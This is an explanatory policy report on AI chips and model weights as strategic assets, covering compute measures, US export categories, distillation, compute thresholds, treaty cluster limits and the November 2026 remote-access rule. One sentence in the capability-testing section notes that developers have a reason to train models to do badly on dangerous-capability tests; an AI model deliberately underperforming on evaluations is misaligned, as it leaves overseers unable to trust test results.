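# Verifying and Controlling AI Chips and Model Weights as Strategic Assets

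## What AI chips and model weights are, and how they differ as assets

AI chips are processors that perform the huge amounts of simple arithmetic that AI requires. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it responds to a user's input. Running an advanced AI system requires both. Governments increasingly treat both as strategic assets, meaning possessions that affect the balance of power between states. The United States restricts exports of the best chips, and AI companies guard the weights of their best models against theft.

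AI chips are physical objects, while a model's weights are a computer file. A leading chip costs as much as a car, and the largest collections of chips draw as much electricity as a city.

### Chips, compute and clusters

AI chips do thousands of multiplications and additions at once, while an ordinary processor works quickly through a varied sequence of instructions. Those two operations make up nearly all of the computation in AI models. The main AI chips are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Nvidia's H100, which analysts compare other chips against, cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022.

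Very few companies can make such chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all of them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply most of their fast memory, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the lithography machines that print their finest features. Huawei's Ascend chips come from a separate Chinese manufacturing chain and accounted for about 6% of AI chips in 2025.

Compute is the computing power that trains or runs AI models, and a stock of compute consists of chips and the power, cooling and networking needed to use them. The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Because stocks mix several generations of hardware, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations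 by that of the H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

The unit counts arithmetic but leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which matter a good deal for running models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a sense of the error by reporting that, in one year, the world's 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

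A language model takes in text as a string of numbers, combines them with its own stored numbers through a long chain of multiplications and additions, and outputs a probability for every possible next word. The stored numbers, called weights or parameters, start out random, and training adjusts them. Training software runs a passage through the model, measures how far its predictions were from the actual next words, calculates what small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes all those changes. It repeats this with new text, over trillions of words. Developers then train the model further on conversations, code and problems with checkable answers.

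Training the largest models takes so much computation that developers must use very large clusters, which are thousands of chips wired together to work as one machine. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5×10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train and is the largest training run known to Epoch AI. One A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, performs about 3×10^14 operations per second and would need about 53,000 years to train it. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on 25,000 A100s. That cluster would need a little over two years to train Grok 4, even if every chip ran at full speed all the time, which no real cluster achieves. xAI used the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s.

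The chips also have to sit close together. In each training step, they divide the work and must then combine their corrections to the weights before the next step can start, so slow connections leave expensive hardware idle. One rack of Nvidia's GB200 system, a little over two meters tall, holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, around ten times as much as a rack in a data center built for other purposes. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid past the chips and expel the heat outdoors through rows of large chillers, which are visible in satellite images.

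Companies can split a training run across several sites to use spare electricity in different places, but every link between sites adds points of failure. Before the first gigawatt sites opened, Epoch AI tentatively expected single-site training to remain the norm for two more years. Compute in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The computing capacity of the largest site has grown more slowly, doubling every seven months since August 2024 (about 3.3-fold a year), according to Epoch AI. If both trends hold, the largest runs will eventually outgrow any single site, unless developers let them run for longer.

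### Weights, copying and inference

After training, a model consists of its weights and a modest amount of software to run them. If a model has one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, the file is one terabyte, or 8×10^12 bits. A 10-gigabit-per-second link can transfer it in 8×10^12 ÷ 10^10 = 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. A 100-megabit-per-second home connection would take about 22 hours.

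Actual models fall in this range. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Tunguz (2026), so at one byte each, copying them over the faster link would take about 37 minutes. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning its developer has published the weights for anyone to download. A closed model's weights stay on servers the developer owns or rents, but a thief who gained access could copy a model of the same size over the same link in the same time. The copy would work as well as the original, and the owner may not notice the theft because the original stays in place.

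A gigawatt data center is at the other extreme. Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, the largest by power in November 2026, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, computing power equal to roughly 700,000 H100s, and capital costs of $35 billion. Analysts at the broker Bernstein estimate a similar cost of $35 billion per gigawatt, well below the $50–60 billion that Nvidia gave investors, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025).

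Construction takes a few thousand workers and, for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, around two years. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years for the large sites that Epoch AI follows. Once the roof is on, Epoch AI allows 150 days by default for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster faster, in 122 days, though that site opened at a fraction of a gigawatt. These times exclude designing and making the chips, and IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* puts design alone at a year or longer.

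According to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes research and podcasts on AI, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing in 2025 to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips. Each carried a suitcase with 15 hard drives of training data, because sending that much over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on the rented servers and fly home with the model's weights, so the chips could stay in Malaysia.

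Anyone who has the weights file still needs chips to offer a service with it. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. As a rule of thumb, generating each fragment of a word takes two operations per weight in use, or about 2×10^12 FLOP for a model that uses a trillion weights at once. That is far less computation than training takes, but the total grows because a popular service answers millions of people, and AI agents that work for hours produce far more text than a chatbot does. The weights also have to fit in the chips' memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them just to hold its weights.

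### The two assets compared

| | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Can two parties use it at once? | No. Owners can rent out time on a chip, but one party's work displaces another's. | Yes. Every copy works as well as the original. |
| Can outsiders see it? | Large clusters, by their cooling equipment and power supply. A few racks in an ordinary building, hardly. | No. A file gives no outward sign of itself. |
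| Can the owner move it? | Chips travel as freight, but power and cooling stay behind, so a working cluster takes months to move. | Yes, over a network or on a drive, in minutes or hours. |
| Can an attacker destroy it? | Yes, and damage to the power supply or cooling can also put it out of use. | Only by reaching every copy. |
| How fast can the owner replace it? | One to four years for a large site, less if spare chips and buildings exist. | Minutes from a backup; months of training without one. |
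| How fast does it lose value? | About four years at the frontier, with useful work after that. | It never stops working, but the lead it gives fades within months. |

A satellite image can show that a building holds a great deal of computing hardware, but outsiders often cannot tell who is using it. Public sources also miss much of the world's AI compute. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had located 86 sites, which held an estimated 44% of the total.

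For chip designs from 2017 onward, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Goldman Sachs cites typical estimates of four to six years for a chip's useful life. But a fixed stock of chips shrinks as a share of the world's compute well before the chips wear out, because the world's total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. At that rate, a country with 10% of the world's compute that stopped buying chips would have about 3% a year later.

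Being the only owner of a set of model weights becomes less of an advantage over time. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) cites research that the compute needed to train a model of given ability halves about every eight months, as developers find more efficient methods. Competitors can therefore reach the same level with less and less hardware. But weights can lose most of their commercial value and keep much of their danger, because a model that could help its user attack computer networks can still do so after a better one appears.

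Chips and weights complement each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that national power will depend on both the capability of AI systems and the number of chips available to run them. A thief with a frontier model's weights could run the model on a dozen or two chips, which may be enough to plan one cyberattack, but would need a cluster to do the work of a large skilled workforce. A party with a large cluster but no weights would need months to train a comparable model.

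Open-weight models weaken this dependence because anyone with chips can now start from a downloaded model instead of training one from scratch. Cheaper hardware also weakens it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

### Who holds compute, and how far open models trail

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports the most recent estimate of where the chips have gone, made from customs records in October 2026: 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an older survey that covered only large clusters, gave about 75% for the United States and 15% for China.

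The October shares imply that the United States has around seven times China's compute, while 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at roughly 16. Such estimates differ partly because they count different things. Epoch AI's tally by owner leaves out smuggled chips, which its median estimate puts at about a third of China's total. A tally by location leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Either way, the American lead is large, and comparisons of single sites show it too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, which is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

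Private companies hold what is often called "American compute", so the term can mislead. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent the great majority of the compute they use.

Model capability is much more evenly spread. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The difference in score is about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it had put the lag at three months. The lag varies by skill. In cybersecurity, the strongest open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind closed models in October 2026.

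Four months may be too low even as a general figure. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The analysis includes the caveat that its data are thin, but some understatement is plausible because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

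According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese models, most of which are open-weight, lag by six and a half months across dozens of tests. China has between a seventh and a sixteenth of America's compute, so an advantage in chips evidently does not produce a proportionate advantage in models. Part of the explanation is distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

### The comparison with uranium

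People who want governments to control AI chips often compare the chips to uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues note that securing uranium let states negotiate treaties and limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and they see a similar role for chips. They treat weights as sensitive information to protect. If the comparison is extended to weights, chips correspond to enriched uranium and weights to the bomb design.

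The comparison between AI chips and enriched uranium holds up fairly well. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists five properties that make compute a good point of control: frontier AI requires it, large amounts of it are detectable, suppliers can withhold it, inspectors can measure it, and few companies produce it. Enriched uranium has all five, and TSMC's factories are the equivalent of enrichment plants. Model weights resemble a nuclear weapon design, up to a point. Both are information that can be carried in a pocket, and neither can do damage without a physical ingredient, which is chips for the weights and enriched uranium for the design.

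But a weights file is much closer to the finished product than a bomb design is. Someone who steals a bomb design must still obtain the uranium, machine it and build the explosive assembly around it, and the bomb may not work. Someone who steals weights can load them onto chips and, within hours, have the same system that the developer spent months and a lot of money training. Chips also differ from uranium because a thief can rent them by the hour from another country, they can run one model after another without being used up, and developers use them to produce the weights in the first place.

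Nuclear inspectors can also infer a good deal about uranium's purpose by measuring its enrichment, which is a few percent for most power reactors and around 90% for weapons. An AI chip's hardware doesn't indicate its purpose in this way, because the same chip can rank advertisements or train a frontier model. Google and Meta use a great deal of compute for recommendations and advertising, and Epoch AI judges that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the frontier laboratories.

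The biggest problem with comparing chips to enriched uranium is quantity. The amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes little from decade to decade. If the compute needed for a given AI capability halves every eight months, as Egan reports, then the same capability will need only an eighth of the chips after two years and a sixty-fourth after four. The newest models are an exception for a time, because each generation needs more compute than the last. The comparison therefore works best at the frontier and worst for capabilities that are already a few years old.

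## Deciding which chips, data centers and models are covered

Before a government can control AI chips or model weights, it has to define which ones are covered. Neither has a physical property that separates the dangerous from the harmless, as enrichment does for uranium, so officials choose a quantity they can calculate and set a threshold for it.

Officials use "classification" to mean both sorting products into export categories and making information secret. A company whose chip is in a controlled export category can still advertise the chip and sell it at home, and needs a license only to send it to certain countries or buyers. Someone who holds secret information may not share it with anyone who lacks clearance, at home or abroad. US rules on commercial chips and weights have relied on export categories. Making privately developed weights secret is so far only an idea, though it has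 a precedent in nuclear law.

### Chips and servers

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of items that need export licenses. In each entry's code, the first digit gives the field (3 for electronics, 4 for computers) and the letter gives the kind of item (A for equipment, D for software, E for technology, meaning know-how such as blueprints). Category 3A090 covers AI chips, and 4A090 covers the computers and circuit boards that contain them. Codes ending in ".z" cover hardware from other categories, such as servers with encryption features, if the chips inside are fast enough.

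The main measure of a chip is its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The industry counts it as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. An H100 performs about 494.5 trillion of them per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,800. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Manufacturers therefore cannot change a chip's TPP by quoting its speed in a different number format.

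If the limit were on TPP alone, a manufacturer could avoid it by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones and wiring them together. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimeters. The H100 has 814 square millimeters of silicon and a density of about 19. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the limits. Category 3A090.a covers chips with either a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of 5.92 or more. Category 3A090.b covers weaker chips, with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

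Chip makers have repeatedly designed products to fall just outside the limits. The original controls of October 2022 covered a chip only if it met a threshold for arithmetic speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia lowered the link speed of its A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes per second, left their arithmetic speed unchanged, and sold them to China as the A800 and H800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link speed test and added a test of performance density, which is arithmetic speed per unit of silicon area. Within weeks, Nvidia had three new chips ready for Chinese customers. The figures below are calculated from the chips' published speeds and silicon areas.

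| Nvidia chip | TPP | Density | Category after October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Neither |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | Neither |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | Neither |

The H20 is 32 points below the TPP limit of 2,400, the L20 is just below the density limit of 3.2, and the L2 is just below the TPP limit of 1,600. Nvidia built the H20 from the same silicon as the H100 and switched off much of the H20's circuitry, which lowered both its TPP and density.

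The H20 also exposed a weakness in the measure. To generate each fragment of a word, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, so memory speed often limits inference more than arithmetic speed does. The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP, but its memory is faster, at 4 terabytes per second against 3.35, so for some inference work it is as good as the chip it replaced. The bureau responded in December 2024 with separate controls on high-bandwidth memory, and in April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license.

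Some exporters don't have all the facts they need to classify a chip. For example, a factory that makes chips from a customer's design may not know how fast the finished product will be. Under rules amended in the Federal Register (2026), the bureau presumes that certain advanced logic chips belong in 3A090.a unless the factory overcomes the presumption, for instance by showing that an approved company designed them.

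These categories determine when an exporter must apply for a license, and officials then decide whether to grant it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but those chips still need a license.

For data centers, officials add up the TPP of all the advanced chips. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power sets a limit of 12 million "aggregate TPP" for customers from China and other restricted countries, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Each H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 of them. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a figure of 750. The total includes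 chips in linked data centers, so an operator cannot get under the limit by dividing the chips between buildings.

### Category 4E091 for model weights

In January 2025 the bureau created the first US export category for model weights, 4E091. It covered the weights of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. The bureau defined weights as any value learned during training. "Operations" included the initial training and everything after it, such as fine-tuning, but excluded collecting and cleaning the data.

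The Bureau of Industry and Security also set out how to count training operations. Running a piece of training data through a model takes two operations per weight, as in inference, and working out how to correct the weights takes another four. Training therefore takes 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of pieces of data, which for a language model are word fragments. A model that uses a trillion weights at every step would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion word fragments. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed would perform that many operations in about 29 days.

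The bureau gave two reasons for choosing 10^26. Companies had already stored the weights of smaller models all over the world, so controlling them would have achieved little. US government experts also expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities, such as weapons development, considerably easier.

The category had three exemptions:

- **Published weights.** Any model whose developer had published the weights was exempt, whatever its size. At the time the bureau knew of no open-weight model above 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks "for now".
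- **Models built on published ones.** A company could take an open-weight model, train it further and keep the result private without entering the category, as long as the extra training stayed within a limit. The limit was 2.5×10^25 operations or 25% of the compute needed to match the best open-weight model, whichever was higher. (The rule's preamble has 2×10^25 instead.)
- **Models weaker than the best open one.** A closed model was exempt if its training took fewer operations than a developer would need, using the best published methods, to match the most capable open-weight model on a set of common benchmarks.

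Under the last exemption, the effective limit could rise. If matching the best open-weight model took 3×10^26 operations, every closed model below that figure would be exempt, and the limit for models built on published ones would rise to 7.5×10^25. The reasoning was that nobody has a motive to steal a model when a better one is free to download. Open-weight models are now about four months behind closed ones, by Epoch AI's estimate, so the category would have had to keep moving upward to stay close to the frontier.

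Exporters needed a license to send covered weights anywhere in the world. The bureau would deny applications by default, except for the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies headquartered in those places could receive weights in most countries without a license if they met security conditions. Letting foreign customers use a model over the internet required no license, because the weights stayed where they were.

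The category also reached far beyond the United States. The bureau treated a data center full of US-controlled chips as a factory and the weights produced there as its product. *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025), by the law firm Simpson Thacher & Bartlett, gives the example of a Chinese company that trains a model in China on such chips and would have needed a US license to transfer it to another Chinese company in China. The bureau probably could not have detected or stopped such a transfer.

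4E091 was never enforced. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) reports that the Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. The administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the bureau formally removed 4E091, along with its provision on foreign-made weights, in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026.

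### Training compute as a measure of danger

The bureau called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) more cautiously call the size of the initial training run "sometimes a proxy for risk".

Compute thresholds appeal to regulators mainly because developers set a compute budget before training starts. A company therefore knows in advance whether its model will exceed the threshold, and a government can act before the model exists. Two rival states could also agree on a threshold without agreeing about what makes a model dangerous. But a model can stay under the threshold and still become dangerous in at least three ways.

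**Better algorithms.** Research that Egan cites suggests that the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations in January 2025 would need only about 1.5×10^25 by November 2026. A fixed limit of 10^26 would not cover it. Regulators could lower the limit at the same rate, but it would then reach 10^24 in about four and a half years. Around 760 H100s can do that much training in under six weeks, so the rule would cover very many companies and universities.

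The bureau, by contrast, specified that the compute threshold for exempting weaker models should not fall as algorithms improved, so that it would be clear which models were exempt. Its broader policy was not to control models behind the frontier, because it expected similar ones to be available from foreign sources. That policy makes sense for preserving a lead over China, but less sense for another of the bureau's stated worries, that a terrorist group could have permanent access to a model's abilities, because those abilities do not become less dangerous with age.

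The exemption for weaker models also failed to account for secret training methods. It converted capability into compute using the best published methods, so a company with better private ones could train a model that beat every open-weight model and still fall below the compute threshold. The bureau noted that private algorithmic advances were one reason closed models were ahead of open ones.

Suppose a company trains a large closed model with 3×10^26 operations, and someone else then distills it by training a small model, with 50 billion weights, on 5 trillion word fragments of its output. Training the small model takes 6 × (5×10^10) × (5×10^12) = 1.5×10^24 operations. That is 1.5% of the 10^26 limit, even though the small model may have picked up many of the large model's skills.

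4E091 covered this case. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent training it too. The full 3×10^26 operations would therefore count toward the small model in the example, putting it well over the threshold.

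This closes the gap only if developers report honestly. A developer that has secretly copied a rival's outputs will not report them, and an inspector cannot tell from a model's weights which other models' outputs it was trained on. Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, reports that Anthropic claimed in September 2026 to have disrupted unauthorized distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture. The 10% limit is also generous. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that efforts to block distillation mainly affect post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model for particular tasks. If post-training takes up a small share of the total compute, a developer could use a rival's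 outputs for all of it and stay under 10%.

**More inference.** Developers can make many models more capable after training by letting them work longer on each problem, or by running many attempts and choosing the best. A model with 100 billion weights uses about 2×10^17 operations to write a million word fragments of reasoning, which is one five-hundred-millionth of a training run of 10^26 operations. Even thousands of such attempts would use a tiny fraction of the operations used in training.

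4E091 did not count operations that users spent running a finished model. It could hardly have done so, because the export category applies to a file, and the file is the same whether its owner runs it for a second or a month. The amount of computation an owner can spend running the model depends on how many chips they have, so a government worried about that computation would do better to control chips. Scher and Thiergart accept that future agreements may have to focus on inference or post-training instead of the initial training run.

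Of the three cases, better algorithms weaken a compute limit the most, because they do so even if every developer reports truthfully. A limit on training compute can still identify the few companies that can build the most advanced models in a given year, but it cannot keep a particular dangerous ability out of circulation for long.

### Capability tests

The alternative is to test what a model can do. Examiners might check whether it can break into a protected computer network or give a novice useful help with a biological weapon. A model that passed the danger threshold would be covered regardless of how its developer trained it. This would include models that owe their dangerous abilities to better algorithms or distillation. It could also include models that become dangerous only with more computing at inference, provided the examiners gave them as much computing time as a determined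 user would.

Testing also has serious drawbacks. It comes after training, when a thief could already copy the weights. Examiners may also miss abilities that better prompts, extra software tools or a little more training would bring out, so a pass is weak evidence of safety. And a developer who wants to stay out of a category has a reason to train the model to do badly.

Rival states would also have difficulty confirming that the model being tested is the one the other side actually uses. Scher and Thiergart think secure hardware could help, but they say the science of evaluation is still in its early stages and warn that many important properties may remain impossible to verify.

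Regulators can combine compute limits with capability tests. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can add models below the limit because of their capabilities, so the limit serves as a first screen. 4E091 also combined the two, but its benchmarks could only exempt weaker models from the category, not bring smaller ones in.

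### Cluster limits in draft treaties

Treaty drafters who want to prevent dangerous training, rather than control who receives the results, tend to limit hardware as well. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to superintelligence development, published a draft agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. States would have to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and place it under monitoring. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the institute, suggest a lower limit of eight top-end chips in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

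Sixteen H100s cost around $540,000 at the chip's release price. The limit is far below the 760 or so in the US rule on rented compute because the drafters fear that violators would split up large training runs. Scher and Thiergart point out that if a treaty banned such runs, violators would stop using large data centers and spread the work across many smaller ones. They give a data center with 5,000 chips as an example of a site that could take part, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centers.

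A low limit makes sense for a ban at 10^24 operations. Running at 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform that many, but 760 would need only 38 days. Inspectors therefore could not enforce the ban if the treaty exempted clusters of 760. For a ban at 10^26, a cluster that size would need more than ten years, so inspectors could safely ignore a single one, though they would still have to worry about dozens working together.

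A low limit makes inspection much more work. The world's stock of 17.1 million H100-equivalents is enough for about a million clusters of 16. Most of those chips are in a few large sites, but inspectors would also have to account for university laboratories, small companies and anyone with two eight-chip servers. Algorithmic progress pushes the limit down further because, at the rate Egan reports, 16 H100s will be able to do two years from now what takes 128 today.

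### Making weights secret

Most US secrets are secret because an official classified them. Under the executive order that governs classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. They normally can't classify weights that a company trains with its own money, however dangerous the weights are.

Nuclear weapons information is the main exception, because it is secret without an official having to examine it first. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and the 1954 act that replaced it, define "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material for them, or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. It makes no difference who came up with the information, so according to the act's text, a physicist working alone at home who devises a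 new bomb design has created a secret. Lawyers therefore call such information "born secret".

The act does not cover AI models in general. It might apply to a model that had learned actual bomb designs and could reproduce them, though no court has considered such a case. To cover models more broadly, Congress would have to pass a law making certain weights secret from the moment they are created.

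The best argument for such a law is that export rules do not apply to published information, so 4E091 would not have stopped an American company from putting its most dangerous model on the internet for anyone to download. A born-secret law would prevent that, and it would also apply inside the country, where employees would need background checks to handle the weights and the company would have to store them to government standards. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that if someone diverted a set of weights even once, it would be difficult to stop them from spreading around the world. Supporters of secrecy can reasonably argue that protection should therefore begin as soon as the weights exist, before any official has reviewed them.

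But a law of this kind needs a test that can be applied as soon as the information is created. Nuclear data can be recognized by its subject, but a weights file is a list of numbers, and even its developer may not know what the model can do until after months of testing. Congress would probably have to use training compute as the test, despite the weaknesses described above, or make every large model secret and release most of them later.

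Secrecy would also clash with how companies use weights, because a popular model has to run on thousands of chips in commercial data centers to serve customers, whereas bomb designs can stay in a vault. The nuclear industry faced a milder version of this problem, and Congress loosened the rules in 1954, partly so that private companies could access secret data and build power reactors. AI companies would need similar permits for many more engineers and buildings, and many of their researchers are foreign citizens who could not easily get clearance. Secrecy would also make it harder for outside researchers to study the models for safety flaws.

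The constitutional position is also uncertain. In 1979 the government obtained a court order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the born-secret rule is compatible with freedom of speech. American courts have since treated computer source code as speech. Weights are a harder case because people write and read source code but cannot read a weights file in any ordinary sense.

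The strongest objection is that American secrecy does not bind foreign developers. The born-secret rule suited a period when only the United States had the bomb, and even then the secret lasted only until the first Soviet test in 1949. Chinese companies now publish models that trail the best American ones by several months. Keeping American weights secret could protect about that much of a lead, which may matter a good deal in a crisis, but it would not keep the underlying abilities secret for long.

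A narrower policy would avoid many of these problems. The government can already classify weights that it trains itself or pays a contractor to train, as well as the results of its own tests of commercial models. If those tests showed that a model could help design a weapon, officials could keep the details secret and negotiate security measures with the company, but they would still have no general power to stop it from publishing the weights.

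## Restricting chips and rented computing power

The United States tries to keep advanced AI chips from China through licenses, checks on buyers, stricter rules for some destinations, and control over the few companies that make the chips. Until November 2026, these rules dealt almost entirely with shipments of chips. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent the same chip in a third country, and a new US rule is meant to stop that.

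### How export controls on chips work

A company that wants to export a controlled chip applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security for a license and states who will receive the chip and why. How officials review the application depends on the kind of chip and buyer. They may start from a presumption of denial, which the exporter has to overcome, or a presumption of approval, which means they grant the license unless they have a reason to refuse it. In case-by-case review, they start from neither presumption.

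The need for a license depends on the destination and the buyer. Before November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), advanced chips needed a license to enter about 40 countries, whoever the buyer was. A second rule required a license anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Iran or North Korea. A Chinese firm therefore could not avoid the controls by having a Dutch subsidiary place the order. The bureau also keeps an Entity List of companies to which suppliers may ship controlled goods only with a license.

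Exporters do most of the checking. They have to find out who the buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the chips. Export law treats an exporter who ignores obvious warning signs as having known the truth.

Most AI chips never pass through the United States, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The United States can restrict their sale through the foreign direct product rule. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains that this rule can cover a product with no American parts if American software, technology or essential factory equipment directly produced it. Advanced chip factories depend on American equipment, so a sale from Taiwan to a third country can need permission from the US government.

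The factories are also the easiest place to stop a Chinese company from using a front company to get its designs made abroad, because officials can watch a handful of factories much more easily than they can find thousands of finished chips. The bureau already presumed that certain advanced chips belonged in its strictest category unless the factory showed otherwise. In November 2026 it removed two of the ways to rebut that presumption for designers with links to China and several other countries, according to the National Law Review (2026). Factories and packaging firms now also need a license to send a chip in that category anywhere in the world if its designer lacks approved or authorized status. The license requirement affects friendly countries too. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers cannot qualify as "authorized", so any without approved status already face disruption.

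### Why renting escaped the rules

Export law controls the transfer of goods, software and technical knowledge. A customer who rents computing power receives none of these, but logs in, uploads data and code, and downloads the results while the chips stay where the operator installed them. According to WilmerHale, the bureau had advised companies that such a service fell outside its rules.

Chinese companies took advantage of this by renting capacity in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes. Suppliers could ship chips to a non-Chinese operator in Malaysia without a license, and the operator could rent them to a Chinese customer. The four engineers who carried training data to Malaysia in suitcases had rented about 2,400 chips there, assuming the usual eight per server.

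The bureau says some of these arrangements were already illegal because an existing rule required a license if a Chinese company was the only remote user of a data center or used more than half of its computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's assertions about past arrangements "contestable". Even if the bureau is right, a Chinese company could rent 40% of a very large data center without needing a license under that rule.

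It is also unclear whether the bureau has the legal power to close the gap. It had urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act that would extend its authority to cloud computing, but WilmerHale notes that the bill has not become law. The November rule tries to avoid this problem by regulating the chips rather than the rental service. If an operator starts using its chips to serve a restricted customer, the bureau treats the change as a "transfer" of the chips within the country even though nobody has moved them, and a court might not accept that reading.

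### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to supply advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows it will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies from China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. Officials review applications case by case.

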